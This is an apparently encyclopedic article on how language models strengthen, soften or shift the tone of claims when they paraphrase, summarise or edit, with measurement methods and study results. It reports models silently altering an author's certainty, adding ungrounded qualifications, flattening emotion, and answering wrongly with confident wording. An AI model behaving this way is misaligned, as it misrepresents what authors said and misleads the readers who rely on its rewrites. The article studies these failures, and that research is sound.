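# Hedging, softening and tonal drift in language model output

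## What hedging, softening and changes of tone are

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "I think". A booster, such as "clearly" or "certainly", raises it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often add, drop or swap such words when they summarise a document, edit a draft or answer a question. This can make a claim firmer or weaker than the original. Language models can also change a text's tone, for example by making an angry complaint polite or a dry answer friendly.

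Strengthening makes a claim sound more certain or more general than it was in the source. Softening makes a claim weaker, narrower or less forceful. Tonal drift is a systematic shift in emotion, warmth or stance between a source and a model's version of it, or over repeated rewrites. Models do all three, sometimes in the same paragraph, and not every change is a mistake.

### Hedges and boosters in linguistics

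The technical use of "hedge" goes back to a conference paper by the American linguist George Lakoff, *Hedges* (1972). In the journal version, Lakoff (1973) objected to logicians treating every sentence as either true or false. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins ranked highest, followed by eagles, then chickens and ducks, then penguins, and bats barely counted as birds. Lakoff concluded that "A penguin is a bird" is true to a lesser degree than "A robin is a bird".

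To make this exact, Lakoff borrowed fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. Lakoff roughly estimated that an American man of 5 feet 7 inches was tall to degree 0.3 and very tall to degree 0.1. "Very" therefore works like a mathematical operation that takes the degree of tallness at each height and returns one that is no higher, and usually lower. Hellog (2021), a blog on the history of English, reproduces a passage in which Lakoff's examples of hedges are "sort of", "very", "pretty" and "rather". So the original term covered words that intensify as well as words that weaken.

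Later writers mostly distinguish between hedging and strengthening. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt in words, gives the example "You misunderstood this paragraph". Adding "I am sure that" strengthens the sentence, and changing the verb to "might have misunderstood" hedges it. The plain sentence already commits the speaker to the claim, so a model can strengthen a text just by deleting a "may". On strengthening, the survey cites Ken Hyland, a linguist known for work on academic prose. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites Hyland, for the point that academic writing needs caution.

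Some hedges, which linguists call approximators, make a claim less precise without making the speaker less committed to it. One of Lakoff's examples is "Approximately half of the prime numbers are of the form 4N + 1". A mathematician can assert this without doubt, because only the fraction is imprecise. Other hedges, called shields, show that the speaker is unsure. In "I think half of the patients relapsed", the fraction is precise but the speaker is not certain of the claim. If an editor cuts "approximately", the claim becomes more precise than the source, whereas cutting "I think" makes it more confident.

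Rounding a number can make a statement less precise without adding a hedge word. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people say 50 when they mean 47, and that listeners usually take round figures as approximate. Rounding 52% to 50% is normally acceptable, but changing a round 50% to 52% can mislead, because the precise figure leads readers to think somebody measured it.

One reason people hedge is that they can rarely work out an exact probability, and a word like "possible" lets them give a rough one. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. How people interpret the word also depends on the stakes. They took "possible" to mean a higher likelihood when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

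People also hedge to be polite, which has little to do with evidence. They hedge more with a manager, a teacher or a parent than with an equal. They also hedge to protect themselves, since a firm claim attracts more scrutiny if it turns out wrong. People use the same words for all of these reasons. The "may" in an email to a boss might be pure courtesy, which a rewrite can drop without changing the claim, but in the abstract of a clinical trial "may" is usually part of the finding. A model rewriting the sentence has to tell these uses apart, often from very little context.

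### One sentence, changed five ways

The sentence "The drug may reduce relapse in adults" makes a claim about an effect, at a certain level of confidence, for a certain group of people. Each of the invented rewrites below changes mainly one thing.

| Change | Rewrite | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | The drug reduces relapse in adults. | Certainty goes up |
| Softened | It is possible, though far from established, that the drug reduces relapse in adults. | Certainty goes down |
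| Over-generalised | The drug may reduce relapse. | Scope widens from adults to everyone |
| Warmed | The good news is that the drug may reduce relapse in adults. | Stance turns from neutral to encouraging |

The fifth change, emotional flattening, needs a different example because the original sentence expresses no emotion. Suppose a patient writes, "I am furious that nobody told me the drug may reduce relapse in adults." A model asked to tidy this up returns, "I would have appreciated hearing earlier that the drug may reduce relapse in adults." The new version keeps the medical claim, including "may" and "in adults", but removes the anger, which was a good part of what the patient wanted to tell the clinic.

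Certainty, scope, stance and emotion can change independently, so a single score for how confident a text sounds will miss many of these changes. The over-generalised version keeps its hedge, so a program that counts hedges would not flag it, yet a parent might read it as advice about a child. Over-generalising counts as strengthening under the definition above because it makes the claim more general. One change can also strengthen a claim while another weakens it. "The drug reduces relapse in some adults" is more certain than the original but narrower in scope, and it isn't obvious whether the claim as a whole is stronger or weaker. Researchers have tried measuring changes with word lists, trained classifiers and other language models, and each method needs a way to handle cases like that one.

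### Three standards that can disagree

A change can be called a distortion only relative to some standard. There are at least three possible standards, and they do not always lead to the same conclusion.

Source fidelity is agreement between a rewrite and the text it came from. If the source has "may", the summary should have "may" or something equally tentative. This is the natural standard for summarising, translating and copy-editing, where the user wants someone's claims in a new form. It doesn't depend on whether those claims are true, so a faithful summary of an exaggerated press release is also exaggerated.

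Calibration is agreement between expressed certainty, meaning how sure a text sounds, and how often the claims are true. Ulmer and colleagues give the usual definition. Let ŷ be a model's answer, y the correct one, and p̂ the confidence attached to the answer. The model is calibrated if

p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂

so that, of all the answers it gives with 45% confidence, 45 in 100 turn out right. This is a property of many answers taken together, so no single sentence can pass or fail it. Applying it to ordinary prose also requires a number for each hedge, and the spread of readings for "possible" shows how uncertain that step is.

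Calibration matters most when the user asks a question without providing a source text. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify details such as the headline, date and publisher of news articles from snippets. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The figures are old for this field, but the mismatch is a clear example of poor calibration.

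A claim fits the evidence when it is as strong as the available evidence warrants. Claims can be well calibrated overall without each one fitting the evidence. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. On a morning of black clouds, that forecast would be too low given the evidence.

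Suppose a draft report states, "The drug reduces relapse in adults," based on one trial of 60 patients in which the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. A model edits the sentence to "The drug may reduce relapse in adults." The edit fails on source fidelity because it weakens the author's firm claim, but it fits the evidence, since a small and inconclusive trial supports nothing stronger than "may."

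Real rewrites show the same conflict. Liao and colleagues gave models single paragraphs from computer science papers and asked them to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. In one case GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, replaced the authors' explanation of a result with a statement that the comparisons did not establish it. Judged against the paragraph, this retracted a claim the authors had made. But when the same retraction appeared in another of the model's rewrites, a check against the full paper found it warranted. In another paragraph, the model replaced a conclusion that the authors had confirmed with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", a departure from the source that no better evidence justified.

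Liao and colleagues use the term "defensive writing" only for changes that narrow or question a claim without support in the material the writer was given. Their measure of added doubts counts what they call ungrounded qualifications. For example, a rewrite might raise a possible confound that the original paragraph doesn't mention. If the paragraph reports that a method failed on one dataset, mentioning that failure in the rewrite is grounded caution and tells readers where the conclusion holds.

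The model saw one paragraph and a line saying where in the paper it came from, so a doubt with no basis in that paragraph might still be fair given the whole paper. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims or explanations, but that most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader nothing useful. A study that measured only how far the rewrites departed from the source would have counted both as the same fault.

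Which standard should apply depends largely on the request. A model asked to "fix the grammar" should not change how sure the author sounds, but one asked to "make sure every claim matches the data" should do so wherever the data call for it. Many requests, such as "improve this paragraph", fall between these two, and reasonable people would disagree about how far an editor may go.

### How training shapes wording

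Several stages of training shape a chatbot's wording. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on example prompts with good answers, which the model learns to imitate, including their hedges and tone. In preference training, which comes next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so an answer that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores,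 usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the starting model as a reference.

People in these comparisons normally judge whole answers. If they tend to pick answers that sound surer or kinder, or that raise more caveats, the reward model can learn to score that trait highly even where it doesn't make the answer more accurate. How much of the drift in real models comes from this has to be measured, because a model could also pick up such habits from its original training text or from the fine-tuning examples.

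### Why a changed commitment is an alignment problem

Alignment, in its everyday sense, means getting an AI system to do what the people it works for intend. A user who asks for a shorter paragraph wants the same claims in fewer words. If the shorter version commits the author to something firmer or weaker, the system has not done what the user intended. The failure is easy to miss because the output is fluent and on topic, and the difference may be a single auxiliary verb. The author may then sign the text, and readers will hold the author to what it says.

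Good human editors seem to change the strength of claims all the time, and authors are often grateful, so fidelity cannot be the only standard. But a good editor usually notes in the margin that the evidence looks thin and lets the author decide. A silent change takes that decision away from the author, even when the new wording is better.

OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes passages from it. In one, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants, which "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In the Spec's example, a model may raise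 the possibility that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made. Applied to editing, this would mean that a model may ask whether the anger is wise but should not remove it without telling the user.

Under the Spec, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and where they are uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Tact comes under the value of care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. Models should also approach questions objectively by default. They can argue for one side if a user asks, but not because they guess that the user would like to hear it. This is a rule against sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

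Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec remains a set of principles and rules of action. The October revision removed most of the Spec's detailed style guidance, including the sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity is not a matter of style. The disagreement bears on tonal drift because a developer who regards warmth as a value, and not just as a user preference, has an extra reason to train for it.

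OpenAI's norms have changed over the years. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, and OpenAI meant the Spec partly as guidance for the people who supply and study human feedback in RLHF. By February 2025, the default conversational style was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). A March 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing", so the company evidently saw both as faults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current Spec.

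## How changes in certainty and tone are measured

To check whether a model has kept an author's level of certainty, researchers must measure certainty in both the original and the model's version. The simplest tools count words that signal certainty or doubt. Others identify which claim a hedge applies to, score whole sentences, compare two versions, or check a rewrite against its source material.

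### Word lists

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a word list to study how firmly models explain their verdicts on everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Their confidence markers include "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely", and their uncertainty markers include "seems", "perhaps" and "possibly". The score is

net stance = 100 × (confidence markers − uncertainty markers) / number of words

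so a 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and three uses of "seems" scores −4. The idea comes from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept only markers that worked reliably in their own texts.

Counts of hedges and confidence markers depend on the matching rules. A search for a string of letters finds "possible" inside "impossible" and "certain" inside "uncertain", so the program has to match whole words. Whole-word matching still can't distinguish the hedge in "the drug appears to work" from the ordinary verb in "the drug appears on page 3". Negation causes further errors, because "not clearly" doesn't signal confidence. A negation filter ignores or reverses a marker when "not" or "never" comes shortly before it. With a window of three words, the filter handles "it is not clearly effective" correctly, but it also wrongly ignores or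 reverses the "clearly" in "the drug is not new and clearly works".

Specialists in some fields hedge with phrases that a general list would miss. Radiologists, for example, write "cannot exclude" and "suspicious for". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, included phrases like these in the list they used to find uncertain chest X-ray reports. They studied rewrites of X-ray sentences and of findings from scientific papers. Using another hand-made list, they counted 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in the X-ray sentences and 1.54 in the scientific findings, but they had chosen half of the X-ray sentences for being uncertain.

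A word count also gives every marker the same weight. A text with two hedges and two boosters gets the same net score as a text with none, and swapping "might" for "probably" does not change the score. According to Belem and colleagues, Pei and Jurgens (2021) found that hedges capture only part of the certainty a sentence expresses, and that trained models do better than counts.

### Which claim a hedge applies to

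Suppose a source reads, "The drug reduces relapse, and it may improve sleep," and a model returns, "The drug may reduce relapse, and it improves sleep." Both sentences contain one "may", so a count of hedging words shows no change, even though the claim about relapse is now weaker and the claim about sleep is stronger.

To catch this, a program has to find each hedge and its scope, the stretch of text it applies to. BioScope (Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) is a collection of biomedical texts in which annotators marked words that express uncertainty or negation, along with their scope. The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a common test for competing research teams, covered both detecting uncertain sentences and finding the scope of each hedge. Liao and colleagues cite both as work that separates whether a statement is uncertain from which claim the uncertainty affects.

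Scope labels let a program detect that "may" now applies to relapse instead of sleep. But the labels don't show how much doubt a hedge expresses, so "might conceivably" and "very probably" can be labeled the same way.

### Trained certainty classifiers

A classifier learns from sentences that people have rated for certainty and then scores new ones. Pei and Jurgens trained SciBERT, a fairly small language model for scientific text, to judge separate aspects of certainty, such as how probable a finding sounds or how its authors frame it. For each aspect, the classifier spreads its probability over three classes: certain, uncertain, and not present. Wuehrl and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model on a single overall rating. Belem and colleagues turned such outputs into one number,

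C = P(certain) − P(uncertain)

which runs from −1 to 1.

They then tested whether C changes when certainty changes. Two large models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, edited 400 scientific findings, changing as few words as possible to make each one more certain, less certain, or different in wording only. Belem and colleagues retrained the Wuehrl classifier, because the original was not public, and ran it on these pairs. The median score fell by 1.03 when an edit lowered certainty but rose by only 0.04 when an edit raised it.

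Many ordinary scientific sentences already score close to the maximum for certainty, so stronger wording can barely raise their scores. In one pair, the Pei and Jurgens classifier gave a 0.997 probability of "certain" to a finding introduced with "suggested". After an edit to "strongly support", the probability was 0.999. Most readers would notice that change, but it raised the score by only 0.002. Belem and colleagues suspect that the classifier didn't learn enough about such words from its training data.

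A newer model did not solve the problem. When gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each text separately from 0 to 1, the median difference between the versions was about zero. It often gave identical scores to sentences that differed by one adverb. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from scoring a text with nothing to compare it with.

### Hedges as a spread of readings

A single score also hides the wide disagreement among readers over words like "possible". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, give each hedging phrase a whole distribution of perceived confidence. They use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

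mean = α / (α + β)  concentration = α + β

The mean of the beta distribution is the typical reading of a phrase, and the concentration shows how closely readers agree. Beta(16, 4) and Beta(4, 1) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are about 0.09 and 0.16. A phrase with the Beta(4, 1) distribution therefore gives readers a much vaguer idea of how sure the speaker is.

To build the lexicon, Yeh and colleagues had language models list phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model worked each phrase into 20 sentences based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home", so that knowledge of the facts would not affect the score. Three small language models then rated the confidence of every sentence three times on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers fitted the Beta curve to the resulting ratings, of which there were up to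 180 per phrase.

This lexicon therefore uses models in place of human readers. On a set of statements that people had rated, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, where 1 would mean the same order. That is a strong result, but the test was not fully independent, because the prompt included human ratings of hedging phrases from the same study that supplied the test statements. The models were also instructed to score any sentence without a hedge towards 100. This leaves almost no room for a booster to raise the score, so the lexicon probably distinguishes degrees of doubt better than degrees of emphasis.

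Yeh and colleagues use the distributions to choose hedges that match a target level of confidence. They compare distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance the readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The same distance could measure how far a rewrite has shifted a hedge.

Yeh and colleagues also compare the distributions with the truth. They update a phrase's curve with one observation, whether the answer was right or wrong, then measure how much the curve changes and multiply the result by the concentration. Wrong answers that sounded confident to nearly everyone scored 2.93 on average, while wrong answers that sounded fairly confident, but on which readers disagreed, scored 0.49. The score measures how badly the wording misled people, which is closer to calibration than to source fidelity.

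### Comparing two texts with a language model

To avoid scoring texts in isolation, Belem and colleagues show both versions to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or compares texts in place of human annotators. They start from an ideal function c(x) that gives the expressed certainty of any text x as a number from 0 to 1. For a source x₀ and a model's version x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

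The rewrite sounds more certain than the source if δ is positive and less certain if δ is negative. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It has an upward part (the share with δ > 0) and a downward part (the share with δ < 0). The ratio of the upward part to the downward part is above 1 if rewrites gain certainty more often than they lose it.

Nobody can observe c directly, so the judge estimates the direction and rough size of δ. The procedure for each pair is as follows:

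1. The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, sees the two versions as "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to show which is the original.
2. It writes out what makes each text sound certain or uncertain. Then it chooses from five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B, or clearly B.
3. The researchers ask again with the two texts in the opposite order.
4. If both answers pick the same version, that version counts as more certain, and the weaker label applies where the answers differ in strength. If the answers contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie.
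5. The final label becomes a number from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

The order swap guards against a judge that favours one position. If the judge always chose Text B, it would pick the rewrite once and the source once, and the pair would count as a tie. The swap was needed because the judge tended to reason more thoroughly about whichever text came second. For the scientific findings, between 7% and 18% of pairs got conflicting answers, depending on the task and the model that wrote the rewrite. When GPT-5.1 reviewed these conflicts, it classified half as ties, 11% as losses of certainty and 4% as gains, and could not settle the rest. Treating conflicts as ties therefore seems reasonable, though it may hide slightly more softening than strengthening.

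Belem and colleagues also tested an early version of the judge, with three possible answers, on the deliberately edited findings. It recognised 99 of 100 edits that lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that raised it, so it didn't have the classifiers' blind spot. It did worse on 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, rating 62 as ties, the edited version as more certain in 9 and less certain in 4, and giving inconsistent answers on the other 25.

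If those figures carried over to the final judge, a model that never changed certainty would still score about 13% for distortion, with a ratio slightly above 2. Thirteen cases are too few to establish a bias towards "firmer", and some of these pairs may really have differed slightly. Still, a distortion rate in the low teens may be mostly noise.

### How well the judge matches people

For the main validation, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 American adults with university degrees and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240, using the same five-point scale as the judge. The pairs consisted of scientific findings and their rewrites, so this check doesn't cover the X-ray sentences.

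Participants agreed with one another only weakly, even after a screening test in which they had to give the majority's answer on at least four of five examples. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.25.

Belem and colleagues then compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's, using Kendall's τ, a correlation based on rank order. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47. The judge also beat the retrained SciBERT classifier by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

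Doing better than the average person is a modest standard, because one person's answers contain a lot of noise that averaging reduces. The result supports using the judge to estimate how often a model shifts certainty across hundreds of rewrites, but it gives much less reason to trust the label on any single pair. In one example, an X-ray report said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was difficult to determine whether fluid was there. The judge gave the rewrite the highest possible score for added certainty, which is hard to defend because both sentences leave open whether there was fluid.

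For whole documents, the judge first has to match each claim in the source to its counterpart in the rewrite. Belem and colleagues tried this on 160 pairs of sentences from X-ray reports. But they also used those pairs to improve the instructions, and they describe this as quality control, not validation.

### Distortion and direction: a worked example

The distortion rate and the ratio measure different things. In an invented example, a model rewrites 100 sentences, and the judge finds 30 firmer, 15 weaker and 55 unchanged. The developer then adds an instruction to the prompt and runs the same sentences again.

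| | Firmer | Weaker | Unchanged | Distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 30 | 15 | 55 | 45% | 2 |
| After the fix | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40% | 1 |

The fix removed ten cases of strengthening and added five of softening. The model no longer leans towards greater certainty, but 40 of the 100 sentences still sound more or less certain than their authors intended. A developer who looked only at the ratio would wrongly think the problem was solved. For someone who needs an accurate summary of a medical report, the chance of an altered claim has hardly changed.

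A different fix might instead leave 10 sentences firmer and 5 weaker, which would cut distortion to 15% but keep the ratio at 2. A study should therefore report both numbers. Belem and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the table when they told models to preserve certainty. The ratio came close to 1, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed.

Neither number measures how large the changes are. When only the "clearly" labels counted as distortion, the rate in the study's news-writing task ranged from 4% to 16% across models, compared with 44% to 75% under the ordinary rule. The appropriate threshold depends on the use, since a slight shift may be harmless in a newsletter but matter in a diagnosis.

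### Checking a rewrite against its source

The pairwise judge treats every shift alike, including those the source supports. The coding scheme of Liao and colleagues is designed to separate supported shifts from unsupported ones. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the text sentence by sentence alongside the writer's source material and gives each sentence one of seven labels. It isn't told who wrote the text. In the invented examples below, the source reports that a drug reduced relapse in one trial but did not help patients over 70.

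| Label | Example | Ungrounded qualification? |
|---|---|---|
| Not-shown statement | This trial does not by itself establish that the drug prevents relapse. | Yes |
| Ungrounded doubt | Patients on the drug may also have seen their doctors more often. | Yes |
| Grounded limitation | The drug did not help patients over 70. | No |
| Generic scope | In the settings evaluated, the drug reduced relapse. | Yes |
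| Future work | Larger trials could test other doses. | No |
| Claim | The drug reduced relapse. | No |
| Other | Relapse is a common problem after treatment. | No |

If a sentence fits several labels, it gets the one highest in the table. The main measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words:

R = 100 × ungrounded qualifications / number of words

A 130-word paragraph with two not-shown statements scores about 1.5 per 100 words. Liao and colleagues score the original paragraphs in the same way as a baseline, because a not-shown statement counts even if the model only repeated it from the original.

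Sentence labels don't show what happened to the authors' own claims, so Liao and colleagues track those separately. The coder lists every claim in the original paragraph and marks each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped, retracted or dropped. "Scoped" means the rewrite limits the claim to the tested settings. "Retracted" means the rewrite states that the claim, as originally made, is wrong or unproven. The softening rate is the share of claims that the rewrite weakens or scopes, and the retraction rate is the share that it retracts.

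When more than one status applies, the coder chooses between them using a ranking that places both weakening and scoping above strengthening. If "may reduce relapse in adults" became "reduces relapse in some adults", the coder could count it as softened even though the claim is now more certain. This suits a study of defensive writing, but the scheme can undercount strengthening.

### How well the source-based coding works

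To test the sentence labels, Liao and colleagues had another model write 441 sentences of known types and inserted them into the authors' paragraphs. The coder flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications, and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and grounded limitations. It could not reliably distinguish sentences that take back one of the authors' claims from sentences that deny something they never said, so the study counts both as not-shown statements.

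A second model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the same rewrites and agreed with the coder on 97% of sentences. But most sentences contain no ungrounded qualification, so two coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, was 0.66. The gap between raw and corrected agreement can be much wider. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people checking edited dilemmas agreed on one question 98% of the time, but κ was 0.00 because nearly every answer was "yes".

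Claim tracking is less reliable, especially for retractions. Among 762 claims, the main coder found 11 retractions and two other models found 17 each. One of those models agreed with the main coder on which claims were retracted with a κ of 0.71, and the other with a κ of only 0.35. Most disagreements were about whether a claim had been weakened or retracted, as in sentences where a method "does not by itself guarantee" a result.

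Two PhD students also judged 58 claims, 46 of which the tracker had marked as retracted. Both students saw a retraction in just 18 cases, and at least one did in 28. They found fewer retractions than the main coder, while the other models had found more, which suggests that agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the absolute retraction rates, although every coder found the most retractions in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites.

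The researchers also abandoned another tool, an LLM judge meant to decide whether the evidence supported each of the authors' claims. In a sample of 40 claims, two other PhD students confirmed 9 of the 12 that the judge had called supported, but none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. Without this human check, the researchers might have used very unreliable labels to conclude whether models were mostly correcting exaggeration.

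### Threats to validity

Whether a model appears to strengthen or soften claims depends on how certain the source texts were. A sentence with "proves" can hardly get firmer, and one with "might conceivably" can hardly get weaker. A dataset full of hedges could therefore show more strengthening than softening even if the model changed the wording at random. To test for such floor and ceiling effects, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared how often rewrites strengthened the least certain quarter with how often they weakened the most certain quarter. If the limits of the scale explained the whole imbalance, the two rates should be similar, but for four of the five models they were not. The same judge produced both the ranking and the comparisons, so this check isn't fully independent.

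Length can affect measured certainty because a model told to be brief may cut hedges such as "the evidence suggests that" to save space. In a regression, Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty, but rewriting as news still raised certainty after they controlled for length. Even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, about half sounded more certain for several models. Liao's measure has a different problem with length, since a rate per 100 words can fall while the number of qualifications rises. Over three rounds of self-review, GPT-6 Astra's rate dropped from 1.87 to 1.67, but its paragraphs ended up with more ungrounded qualifications because they had grown much longer.

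Low human agreement is harder to fix. Three members of Belem's team labelled 150 of the deliberately edited pairs. Their agreement (κ) was about 0.74 where the edit had raised or lowered certainty, but 0.22 where it was meant to leave certainty unchanged. People can mostly tell when a claim has clearly changed strength, but they often disagree about whether a small change in wording matters. More annotators would give a steadier average, but that average might still match few readers' judgements.

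A judge may also share the bias it is supposed to measure. If the writing model and the judge both treat "shows" as the normal way to report a finding, the judge may not flag it as a change from "suggests" in the source. Swapping the order of the texts does not correct this. To guard against a related problem, a model's preference for its own text, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword the dilemmas and kept it out of the group of models that judged them. Belem and colleagues repeated their sentence-level analysis with the SciBERT classifier, which has no connection to the GPT models. The distortion rates were lower, but the differences between tasks and fields remained. In Liao's study, AI reviewers gave paragraphs lower scores after an editor removed only the ungrounded qualifications, most of which human checkers had considered redundant. A developer who used such scores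 to choose between models could end up favoring models that add ungrounded qualifications.

Finally, a high score for similar meaning doesn't show that a rewrite kept the original's certainty or tone. To produce these scores, a model usually turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Two sentences about the same drug and the same illness will score close to 1 even if one has "may" where the other has "does". In Belem's edited findings, the median similarity was still close to 1, even though the edits were made specifically to change certainty.

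Similarity scores can also miss changes in style. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts by people. In 87% of cases the similarity score between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95, yet the variation in writing complexity across the texts fell by 21% to 50%. A score that compares each text only with its own rewrite cannot show that the rewrites have become more like one another. It may also miss the lost anger in a patient's complaint, because the polite version is still about the same drug and clinic. Studies of tone therefore need separate scores for opinion, emotion or warmth.

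## Rewriting experiments in which cautious claims become firmer

Belem and colleagues built their pairwise judge to test whether and how a sentence's certainty changes when a model is asked to reword it. They used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Models paraphrased both sets. The models also rewrote the findings as a New York Times journalist might, and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language for a patient.

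Five models did all four tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were the small, cheap models in their families. The other two, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B, can be downloaded by anyone. The first four columns of figures below give the share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source. The last two give the ratio of more certain rewrites to less certain ones.

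| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
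| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The lowest figure, 12.5%, is about what the judge might report for a model that never changed certainty, so it is best read as little or no distortion. The high figures are well above that. One original finding was that peer influence and the culture of a medical specialty "appears to be" important in antibiotic decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased this as a flat statement that these decisions are "heavily influenced" by them.

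Rewriting text as news produced the most change. In one source sentence, some studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could make an amputation wound regenerate. gpt-5.4-nano kept that phrase, but Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini and Qwen began theirs with "Researchers have discovered". Moving from paraphrase to news increased distortion by almost 27 percentage points for Claude and by fewer than 7 for gpt-5.4-nano.

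X-ray sentences changed less than scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have seen many general scientific claims in training and reuse familiar wording, whereas an observation about one patient is new to them. The prompts may also explain part of the difference. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes them to replace words like "may" or "suggests". For X-ray sentences, the paraphrasing prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

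### Firmer more often than weaker, with exceptions

For most models, firmer rewrites were 1.5 to 2 times as common as weaker ones. On the scientific findings, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama produced firmer and weaker rewrites about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, gpt-5.4-nano leaned most strongly towards firmer rewrites, while Llama produced more weaker rewrites than firmer ones.

The exception for Llama depends on how the paraphrases are scored. When Belem and colleagues scored the X-ray paraphrases with their SciBERT classifier instead of the judge, 11.8% of Llama's came out firmer and only 1.2% weaker.

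The overall lean toward firmer claims in science comes largely from the news task. By the judge's ratings, averaged over the five models, 26.7% of scientific paraphrases became firmer and 23.9% became weaker. In the news task, 39.7% became firmer and 24.6% became weaker. The classifier's results again differ, with about 20% of paraphrases firmer and 10% weaker on average, even though it is poor at detecting increases in certainty. Both methods show that news rewriting tends to strengthen claims, but they differ on how far plain paraphrasing does.

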